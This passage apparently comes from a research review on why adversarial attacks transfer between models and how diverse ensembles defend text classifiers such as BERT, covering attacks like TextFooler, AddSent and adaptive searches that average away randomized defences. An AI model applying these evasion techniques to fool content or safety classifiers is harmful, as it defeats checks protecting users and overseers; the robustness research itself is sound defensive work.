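Suppose 200 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. An ordinary input might activate four of them at strength 1, which changes the reading of feature j by at most 0.2. An attacker who activates all 200 at strength 0.1 changes it by 1.0. Many small effects again add up to a large one, but here they come from how the network arranges its features.

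Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the networks they compared, interference was about twice as strong without adversarial training as with it.

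Gorton and Lewis also looked for signs of superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, where nobody can measure it directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild activations from a few features at a time, and these worked better on robustly trained versions of ResNet18. An attack in many small steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the explanation, but they could not change superposition in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much it affects robustness.

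Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because the logistic regression that failed on 99% of altered 3s and 7s has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

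### What superposition predicts for different seeds

Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them calculate the right answer after any change to the input and exclude attacks that altered that answer. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, but when it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions that the interference formula predicts.

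They then trained networks with different seeds and tested attacks built on one network against the others. The result depended on which classes tended to have evidence in the same input.

| Evidence for different classes | Feature arrangement across seeds | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Appears independently | Varies widely | 5% |
| Appears in fixed pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Follows a cycle through all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

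The explanation is that networks learn to separate features that often occur together. Strong correlations in the data leave few good ways to arrange the features, so training from any seed leads to nearly the same arrangement. When features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and an attack that exploits one usually fails on another.

Superposition alone therefore does not predict that seed ensembles fail. In the independent case, the averaging formula suggests that an attacker could need a step about three times as long against ten members with unrelated gradients, though Stevinson and colleagues did not attack an averaged model in these tests. Words occur together in regular ways, and these correlations should make text classifiers resemble the lower rows of the table more than the first.

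Stevinson and colleagues compared how much the directions of different classes overlapped in image classifiers trained with five seeds. The overlaps had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds across four datasets. However, they predicted the attacks well only when the last layer was very narrow. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects on other classes fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the correlation again by making the network use fewer of its dimensions.

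A sentiment classifier has two labels and hundreds of dimensions, so the labels don't have to share directions. Any harmful interference would have to occur among the many features in its earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues leave that case largely to future work, and neither they nor Gorton and Lewis tested text classifiers.

Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights inherit the same arrangement of features, so attacks should transfer between them more often than between separately pretrained models. The 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues pretrained with different seeds would allow a direct test. If attacks did not transfer more often between models with more similar feature arrangements, superposition would be a poor explanation of why attacks on text transfer.

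### Embedding dimension in text classifiers

The linear explanation and superposition imply opposite effects of adding dimensions to a model. Under the linear explanation, attacks get easier because the attacker has more small effects to add up in the dot product. If superposition is the problem, extra dimensions should make attacks harder because features overlap less.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024), Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay trained LSTM sentiment classifiers on film reviews and tweets, using word embeddings of ten sizes from 100 to 1,100 dimensions. They then attacked the classifiers with a method based on TextFooler. The table shows accuracy for some of these sizes.

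| Embedding dimensions | Reviews, no attack | Reviews, attacked directly | Tweets, no attack | Tweets, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 26% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
| 300 | 91% | 29% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| 500 | 91% | 27% | 80.8% | 63.0% |
| 900 | 94% | 24% | 80.8% | 63.8% |
| 1,100 | 93% | 28% | 79.8% | 65.4% |

On tweets, the loss of accuracy under attack fell with every increase in embedding dimension, from 22.2 points at 100 dimensions to 14.4 at 1,100, as superposition would predict. On reviews, the loss ranged from 60 to 73 points and was slightly larger on average for the models with 900 dimensions or more, so the results on the two datasets conflict. The test is also weak, because the attacker could only swap words and the LSTM layers compressed every text to 64 numbers whatever the size of the embeddings.

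Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude from their data instead that an attack works well only on a model with the same embedding dimension as the one it targeted. On reviews, the ten models averaged 27% accuracy on examples built against themselves and 77% on examples built against one another. Even a difference of 50 dimensions seemed to weaken an attack.

Their experiment cannot separate the effect of dimension from that of retraining. Whenever the dimensions matched, the target was the model the attack had searched against, while all other targets were trained separately. The study did not include models with the same dimension but different seeds. Attacks also did not transfer better between models of similar size, as they should if dimension were decisive. Accuracy on reviews averaged 76.9% when the two models differed by 50 dimensions and 77.1% for all other pairs. Separate training,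 including separately learned embeddings, could therefore account for the whole effect.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless propose ensembles of models with different embedding dimensions as a defence. On reviews, a majority vote of three models was 95% accurate without an attack. It was 78% to 86% accurate on adversarial examples built against seven of the ten models, but only 64% to 68% accurate on those built against the other three, which were presumably the ensemble's own members. All of these were transfer attacks, so the vote could be much less accurate under a direct attack.

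## Explanations that point to the data

The members of a seed ensemble share their training data as well as their architecture. If the data contain patterns that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to reverse, training encourages every member to learn them, and all members will fail on the same altered inputs. On this account, a vulnerable network has learned its task well, but from patterns that people would not use.

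### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this account its best-known form. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. This is broader than the meaning used in work on superposition, where a feature is a direction inside the network. With labels y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

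E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input. For some γ above zero,

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

Suppose half of all film reviews are positive, and f is 1 if a review contains more words from a list of praise than from a list of complaints, and −1 otherwise. If f matches the label on 80% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can reverse f on any review by swapping a few words for synonyms on neither list, its usefulness falls to −1, so f is non-robust. If the attacker could reverse f on only a tenth of the reviews where it is right, its usefulness would still be 0.44.

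Ordinary training teaches a model to use any feature that predicts the label, even if an attacker can reverse it. Averaging an ensemble's members does not remove a feature that all of them have learned, because that feature contributes to the part of the gradient they share.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks really learn such features, using the CIFAR-10 photographs:

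1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and changed the pixels slightly until the network chose that class. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

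They also ran the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something that applies to ordinary photographs. The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random targets, the attack may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and the new network could learn from those. Under the fixed rule, every dog in the training set is labelled "frog", so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would also label dogs as frogs in the test and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the faint patterns that the attack added,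 and these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built photographs containing mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these produced a more robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Changing the training data alone helped, but only against very small pixel changes. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after training on the original photographs. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, whereas adversarial training gave 61.6%.

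To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the photographs relabelled by the fixed rule. Architectures that learned more from these photographs were also more vulnerable, when trained normally, to attacks built on the original network. This would be expected if attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features. But five architectures is a small sample, and close resemblance to the original network might by itself explain both an architecture's success on the relabelled photographs and its vulnerability to the attacks.

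### Attacks that use one network's quirks

Not every adversarial example depends on features of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one CIFAR-10 network f but not ten others, f_1 to f_10, trained from different starting weights. The search minimised

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(f_i, x, right label)

where L is the loss. Nakkiran then tested the results on newly trained networks that had played no part in the search. Both attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

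| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the chosen wrong label from the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The private-quirks hypothesis is therefore partly right. The network had a weakness of its own near almost every photograph, and an ensemble should resist attacks that use only such weaknesses. But an attacker has no reason to avoid the weaknesses that networks share. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such quirks exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to the data. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, which strengthens the link between transfer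 and useful features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often a standard attack relies on quirks. They attacked one network and checked how far each successful adversarial example moved the average prediction of four others that differed only in their random seeds. In the table, an example counts as a quirk if it moved that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary photographs of the two classes.

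| Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks that used a quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Attacks depend mainly on an individual network's quirks only when the attacker can change very little. When the attacker can change slightly more, nearly every attack also affects the other networks, so averaging them gives little protection. Crawford and colleagues attribute these shared weaknesses to features of the data. But the networks also shared an architecture and a training method, so we can't identify the cause from the shared weaknesses alone.

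Removing the quirks leaves the shared weaknesses in place. Crawford and colleagues tried a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without changing the loss much. For attacks of size 1/255, it reduced the share of quirks among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to exploit a shared feature stayed at about 3/255, while adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

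Overfitting can also make a network fragile even when the data contain no fragile feature. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave one in ten the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the images, including the mislabelled ones, misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels probably made it fragile. Nakkiran did not test whether this weakness transfers. It might, because all members of a seed ensemble would have to memorise the same mislabelled examples.

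### How useful the fragile features are

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions what the relabelling experiment measures. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, kept the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs and wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. In another experiment, a network trained to read digits labelled clothing photographs as digits. A new network trained on those photographs and labels read 91% of real digits correctly. A network's answers can evidently pass on much of what it has learned, even when they are all wrong.

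Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying a network in this way can produce good test results only if the network's features are useful. They add that Nakkiran's examples matched the first network's answers equally well, but the new network learned nothing useful from them. This is a good defence of the claim that standard attacks alter useful features. But the new network in the relabelling experiment learned from patterns that the first network had selected and strengthened, so its accuracy does not show that it would have found them by itself, as separately trained ensemble members would have to. Transfer between such members is better evidence that networks find the same patterns independently.

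Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile features remain useful under other kinds of training. They built photographs containing mainly the features of an ordinary classifier and used them to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, while the other three trained networks without labels to match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing parts or remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with normal photographs. In the worst of the four cases, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for fragile features and 0.791 for robust ones.

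Attacks also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a type of training. This weakens the claim that the features are properties of the data alone, but it gives no reason to think seed ensembles are safer, because their members all train in the same way.

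Removing fragile features from a dataset may also be impossible. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile and robust features rest on the same patterns. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that networks trained on the supposedly robust photographs went back to using fragile features.

### Shortcuts in text

Fragile features in photographs usually look like noise, but those in text can often be described plainly. In question answering, a sentence that shares many words with the question usually contains the answer, so keyword overlap is a useful feature. The distracting sentences in AddSent mislead systems that rely on this feature because they share many words with the question but don't answer it.

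Jia and Liang also tested a non-neural system, a logistic regression. This linear model scores possible answers using hand-designed features. AddOneSent allows the fairest comparison because it adds the same distracting sentence for every system.

| F1 score | No attack | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Average of 15 neural systems | 77.1 | 47.7 | 37.2 |

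Logistic regression lost 40% of its score under AddOneSent and 54% under AddSent, while the neural systems lost 38% and 52%. The weakness is therefore not limited to neural networks, and explanations that require hidden layers, such as superposition, are unnecessary for this attack. The comparison does not rule out the linear explanation, since logistic regression is linear. It also does not prove that the neural systems failed for the same reason, because they learned their own features, while people chose the features for logistic regression.

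The effect of question length suggests that the neural systems relied on keyword overlap. AddSent changes at least one word of the question before turning it into a distracting sentence. In a short question, this can remove most of the overlap between the question and that sentence. Of the questions that BiDAF's ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed.

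Jia and Liang point out that attacks on image classifiers exploit too much sensitivity to changes that do not matter, whereas their own attacks on text models exploit too little sensitivity to changes that do, such as a different name or date. The definition of a non-robust feature covers both cases, because each involves a useful pattern that an attacker can reverse without changing the right answer.

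Single words can also indicate a label, as "Wikileaks" did in the fake-news classifiers of Pal and Tople. Annotation habits can create such words. In natural language inference, a crowdworker asked to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" may simply write "Nobody is playing a guitar". If many do this, "nobody" becomes a sign of contradiction, and a classifier can often predict the label from the second sentence alone. It may then wrongly label "Nobody is in the street" as a contradiction of "The street is empty". The word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues probably exploit similar habits, since the rules work on many different networks.

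Shortcuts differ in how easily models learn them. Some methods use a small second model to detect shortcuts so that the classifier relies on them less. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that no single small model worked best for every kind of shortcut.

Ensemble members trained on the same data can still rely on a shortcut to different degrees. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT models on the same text with different seeds, and the models differed widely in how strongly they relied on word overlap. Tests by Khan and P in 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can matter far more than the seed. Differently fine-tuned versions of one model varied greatly in their resistance to inserted instructions, while a new seed made little difference. However, those versions may have differed in more than their data.

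### Separating the data from the network

The two kinds of explanation can be compared by changing the data and the architecture separately. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports such an experiment on MNIST digits. Two small networks of different sizes were trained on one half of the training set, and a third network was trained on the other half, with 30,000 images in each half. The adversarial digits were altered somewhat more than necessary to fool their source network.

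| Source and target network | Digits that fooled the target |
|---|---|
| Same data, different size | 96% and 98% |
| Different data, same size | 27% and 43% |
| Different data, different size | 22% and 50% |

Each row gives the rates in both directions. Random noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3% of digits. Changing the training data reduced transfer far more than changing the size of the network, which supports explanations that point to the data. But if the cause were fragile features common to all handwritten digits, transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data should have stayed high, because both halves would contain those features. Many of the weaknesses apparently came from chance patterns in the particular 30,000 images used for training. The experiment also varied the architecture very little, since all three networks were of the same simple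 type.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared more varied models. When they trained copies of a model on separate sets of 10,000 digits, at least 49% of adversarial digits transferred between neural networks and more than 94% between logistic regressions. When they trained different kinds of model on the same digits, 91% of the examples built on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine and 87% fooled a decision tree, but neural networks misclassified at most 38% of the examples in this second comparison. The attacks in the second comparison made somewhat smaller changes, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, but shared data evidently do not guarantee high transfer.

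*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* makes the same point with an altered MNIST. Linear and quadratic classifiers were both vulnerable, yet attacks failed to transfer between them. Transfer also depends on the training method. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples built on adversarially trained image models transfer unusually well, even to different architectures.

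The two accounts therefore explain more together than either does alone. The data determine which patterns predict the label, and the architecture and training method influence which of these patterns a model learns. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues already combined the two in 2014. It assumes that networks resemble a linear classifier, and that this classifier changes little from one sample of the data to another because learning algorithms generalise.

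A similar experiment on text would attack one fine-tuned BERT classifier and test the altered texts on four kinds of target: a copy fine-tuned with another seed, a copy fine-tuned on different reviews, a different architecture trained on the same reviews, and a model that differs in both. If the fine-tuning data were the main cause of transfer, changing the reviews should reduce it more than changing the architecture would. The BERT copies would still share their pretraining, so the experiment should also include separately pretrained ones. Reviews from the same website would share their writers' habits, so high transfer between models trained on two halves of one dataset would be hard to interpret.

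A more direct test would be to remove a known shortcut from the training data and repeat the attack. Jia and Liang came close to this when they retrained a single BiDAF model on paragraphs with automatically generated distracting sentences at the end. Its F1 score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the distracting sentence at the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without this training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The new data made keyword overlap less reliable but contained another shortcut.

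## Ensembles built so that their members differ

If seed ensembles fail because their members share weaknesses, training the members to have different weaknesses should make the ensemble harder to fool. Researchers have tested this on images since 2019 and on text since 2020. The resulting ensembles usually stop attacks designed against a single member. Few have been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence, and those few did much worse.

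### Penalties for similar members

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to make the members' gradients point in different directions. They added a penalty to the training loss, called the gradient alignment loss or GAL:

GAL = log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b))

Here J_a is member a's loss, ∇J_a is its gradient with respect to the input, and the sum runs over all pairs of members. The exponential gives the most similar pair the most weight. If three members have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first pair accounts for 53% of the sum, so training mainly reduces that pair's similarity. The averaging formula implies that lower similarity should force the attacker to take longer steps.

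*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces ADP, a method that trains members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong answers. Suppose three members each give a photograph of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat. If all three put most of the remaining 10% on "dog", a perturbation that raises the probability of "dog" may fool all three. ADP rewards members for spreading the 10% differently, so that one puts most of it on "dog", another on "frog" and another on "ship". It measures this difference as the volume spanned by the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities. The volume is always zero when there are more members than wrong classes, so ADP needs a task with enough labels.

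*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly targets non-robust features. It takes two photographs, say of a ship and a dog, and slightly alters the ship photograph until one member's internal activations resemble those for the dog. The picture still looks like a ship, but it contains faint patterns that this member associates with dogs. The other members then train on the picture with the label "ship", which teaches them not to rely on those patterns.

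All three methods did well on photographs, especially against transfer attacks, but stronger attacks removed much of the gain. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences, including ADP. In the *TRS* experiment on digits, an ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity also failed once the attack took many small steps.

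These failures are consistent with the idea that shared weaknesses are the cause. A penalty can make the members' gradients differ while their decision boundaries stay close together, so the members may still share weaknesses.

### The same penalties on text

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, compared GAL and ADP on text classifiers with a plain ensemble of five recurrent networks, which apparently differed only in their random choices. The tasks were film-review sentiment, hate speech and clickbait headlines. Three attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which misspells important words) searched for adversarial examples against each defended system as a whole. The table shows averages over the three tasks and, for robust accuracy, also over the three attacks.

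| Recurrent network | F1, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.86 | 27% |
| Plain ensemble of five | 0.89 | 24% |
| Ensemble with ADP | 0.88 | 28% |
| Ensemble with GAL | 0.88 | 36% |
| SHIELD | 0.87 | 54% |

This is one of the few direct attacks on something close to a seed ensemble of text classifiers. Averaging five networks raised ordinary performance by three points but lowered robust accuracy by three points.

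ADP could hardly have worked here, because two of the tasks have two labels and the third has three. Five members therefore always outnumber the wrong classes, so the volume is always zero. GAL gained nine points over a single model, which supports the shared-weakness explanation. With convolutional networks it gained 13 points, from 24% to 37%, but almost two thirds of that gain came from clickbait and very little from film reviews, where TextFooler still reduced the GAL ensemble to 3% accuracy. The penalty may also have contributed little to the clickbait gain, because under PWWS a plain ensemble of convolutional networks reached 78% on that task, compared with 57% for one network and 80% for the GAL ensemble.

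### Output heads with random weights

SHIELD itself keeps a trained classifier and replaces only its last layer. Five small networks, called heads, each read the same internal features and produce scores z_j. The final scores are

(1/5) Σ_j α_j w_j z_j

where w_j depends on how well head j suits the text and α_j is partly random. Training also penalises heads whose gradients are similar. For BERT, the heads add only about 8% to the number of parameters, whereas five separate copies would multiply it by five.

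The design interferes with the attacker's search. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one and measuring how far the correct label's score falls. Suppose deleting "terrible" would lower the score by 0.3 if the same head scored both texts, but the shortened text goes mainly to another head that scores the correct label 0.4 higher. The search then records a rise of 0.1 and passes over the best word to attack.

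Le and colleagues ran 14 attacks on SHIELD. Across the three main attacks and three tasks, SHIELD raised average robust accuracy from 31% to 58% for BERT and from 21% to 62% for RoBERTa. On film reviews, though, the recurrent network needed both parts of the design to improve much. Its accuracy under PWWS was 9% without a defence, 8% with random weights alone, 7% with diverse heads alone and 30% with both. On clickbait, by contrast, diverse heads alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 37% to 80%.

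Thirteen of the 14 attacks search step by step. The exception, SCPNA, rewrites whole sentences according to fixed templates, so misleading scores cannot misdirect it. Across recurrent networks, BERT and RoBERTa on the three tasks, SHIELD raised accuracy by an average of 29 points under TextFooler but only 3 points under SCPNA. The gap may arise because rewritten sentences are harder to classify, but it would also be expected if SHIELD mostly hid the models' weak spots from the search without removing them.

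Le and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about SHIELD. Such an attacker could exploit the layers below the heads, which SHIELD leaves unchanged. An edit that fools the original classifier by distorting its internal features also distorts the input to all five heads. The attacker can search for such edits on a copy of the original classifier, which has no randomness. Le and colleagues write that they designed SHIELD against direct attacks rather than transfer attacks.

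### Random choice and dropout at test time

A simpler way to use randomness is to pick one member at random for each query. Le and colleagues considered this but rejected it because it requires several full models and does not guarantee that they differ enough.

Choosing one member at random for each query also protects less than a majority vote when an edit fools only a minority of members. If an edit fools one of three members, the vote is always right, but the random choice is wrong a third of the time. An attacker who can submit the same text five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from the random choice. If the edit fools two of the three members, the vote is always wrong and the random choice is right a third of the time.

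Dropout, normally used only in training, works in a similar way if a defender leaves it on at test time. Each query then goes to a random partial network. These partial networks share weights, so they are probably more alike than separately trained members.

The attacker can remove most of the randomness by averaging. Suppose a word swap lowers the expected margin by 0.1, but the margin varies randomly between queries with a standard deviation of 0.5. One query gives almost no information about the swap, but the average of 100 queries has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the effect becomes visible. An attacker with a copy of the model can average gradients over many random masks in the same way. The attack then targets the expected output, which is the plain average of the ensemble if the model picks a member at random.

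Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this approach on image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One defence they tested switched off units at random during classification, much like dropout, and its robust accuracy fell to 0%. Randomness can still make an attack on text harder, since a hundredfold increase in queries may be more than the attacker can manage or may draw attention.

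### Different attention patterns

SHIELD's heads all depend on the same features. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, therefore made the members differ near the input. A transformer's attention scores determine how much each token draws on every other token. PAD adds small learned changes to the first attention layer of BERT or RoBERTa, which gives three members that share almost all their weights. A penalty then pushes their attention apart:

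L = −(1/n) Σ_t det(D_t D_tᵀ)

For each of the n tokens in a text, D_t contains the members' attention scores for token t, with each member's vector of scores scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that these vectors span. It is 0 if two members attend to the same words in the same proportions and 1 if all three vectors are at right angles. In "I like this movie, it is really nice!", one member might rely on "like" and another on "nice", so replacing "like" would mislead only the first.

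Yang and colleagues attacked 500 texts per task. These are the robust accuracies for BERT on single sentences from film reviews:

| Attack | No defence | SHIELD | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 61.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 33.0% | 64.4% | 72.5% |
| BertAttack (words suggested by BERT) | 26.4% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| VIPER (look-alike characters) | 52.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
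| SCPN (rewritten sentences) | 53.1% | 53.2% | 57.5% |

PAD gained 22 to 47 points against the three attacks that target the words that most influence the output, but only 3 to 4 points against the other two. SHIELD shows the same pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that look-alike characters and rewritten sentences take the text too far from the training data for any member to handle. Another possibility is that both defences mainly disrupt attacks that rely on the model's scores.

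The argument for PAD starts from an earlier finding that, for about 91% of film reviews, BERT correctly classified more than 90% of the possible word-swapped versions. If the few versions that fool each member differ from those that fool the others, a vote should correct most of the errors. But an attacker searches for the versions that still fool the vote, and with enough tries can find one even if the members' errors are independent.

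Yang and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, such as a search against the average of the three members' scores. They also did not test a plain seed ensemble, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the attention penalty. Using five members instead of three added about two points.

### Different architectures

*SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) combines five kinds of classifier: a CNN, a BiLSTM, and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. It assumes that an attack has fooled one member. A small network compares the members' probabilities to identify which one was probably fooled, and another predicts whether that member's answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, SEPP discards the answer and averages the others.

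For film reviews that PWWS had altered to fool the CNN, Nguyen-Son and colleagues report these accuracies:

| System | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 88.9% | 22.9% |
| Plain average of five members | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| SEPP, trained on attacks against the CNN | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| SEPP, trained on attacks against the BiLSTM | 96.3% | 90.9% |

The plain average provided nearly all of the gain. A large part of that probably came from including much stronger models, since the large RoBERTa alone was 96.5% accurate on ordinary reviews. Combining the CNN with RoBERTa gave 95.7% accuracy on the altered reviews, while combining the CNN with the BiLSTM gave only 68.0%. A seed ensemble cannot benefit this way because no member is much better than the rest.

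The attack did not use the ensemble when searching for altered texts, so these results measure transfer. Even transferred attacks did more damage when the members were more closely related. Another test combined a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and three models related to BERT, and attacked them with single sentences altered to fool BERT. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 2.3%, while the plain average of the members reached 58.0% and SEPP reached 63.4%. Voting among models of many different designs also did badly in the 2026 study of spam detectors.

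### Different embedding sizes and different parts of the input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues varied the size of the word embeddings and tested their ensembles only on examples built against single models. A fooled member mattered less in a larger vote, and the lowest accuracy on film reviews rose from 64% with three members to 68% with five. The study did not control for the random seed, so it does not show that varying the embedding size helped.

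Members can also read different parts of the input, so that a local change reaches only some of them. Rosenberg and colleagues tried this with nine malware detectors. The first detector read program calls 1 to 140, the second read calls 11 to 150, and so on up to calls 91 to 230. They compared this ensemble with the nine-network seed ensemble, and the table gives the share of altered malware that each caught.

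| Attack | Seed ensemble | Members reading different parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of a substitute model | 73.0% | 56.8% |
| Gradients of the target detector | 47.9% | 86.3% |
| Adaptive: knowledge of the ensemble | 19.7% | 22.7% |

Having the members read different parts of the input nearly doubled detection under one transfer attack but reduced it under the other. Against the attacker who knew the defence, it added only three points. Overlap between the members may explain the small gain, because all nine read calls 91 to 140, so any call inserted there reaches every member.

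A defence with a single detector caught 38.8% of the malware altered by an adaptive attacker, more than any of the six ensembles in the study. It merged calls with similar functions, such as two versions of the same network request, and raised an alarm if merging them changed the detector's confidence too much.

### Averaging over edited copies of one text

Some defences that their designers call ensembles use only one model. They make many altered copies of the input, classify each copy with that model and combine the answers. The members of such an ensemble are the same model given different inputs, rather than models trained differently.

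Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, introduced a simple version called Sample Shielding. It draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words or sentences, and takes a majority vote. The method relies on attackers changing as little as possible. If an attack changes three words and needs all three changes to succeed, only about 3% of the samples contain all three, so the vote should be right. The protection weakens if the attacker keeps changing words after the classifier's first mistake.

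Rusert and Srinivasan first tested an attacker who had a copy of the classifier but did not know about the sampling. On film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 1%, and voting over samples of sentences restored it to 78.1%. Sampling either sentences or words, whichever worked better for the type of text, cut the attacks' success rate from about 90–100% to 13–36%. Short texts need samples of words rather than sentences. On news items averaging 43 words, sampling sentences raised a CNN's accuracy under TextFooler from 0.4% to 13.2%, and sampling words raised it to 77.3%.

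When the attacker knew about the sampling and searched against the shielded classifier, the attacks succeeded 10% of the time or less, with one exception. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker could ignore it and use the earlier method, which worked more often. The attack must therefore have handled the randomness badly, and Rusert and Srinivasan attribute its low success partly to unreliable feedback caused by the sampling. An attacker who averaged over many samples might have done better than in either test.

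Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, altered the embeddings instead. Their method mixes each word's embedding with those of its synonyms in random proportions. It makes 16 mixed copies of a text and averages the model's predictions for them, giving confident predictions more weight. The model also trains on mixed copies. On film reviews, the genetic attack GA reduced an undefended LSTM's accuracy to 0.0%, while the defended one kept 77.2%. Replacing words with whole synonyms instead of mixing embeddings, in both training and testing, gave only 8.1% with the same averaging.

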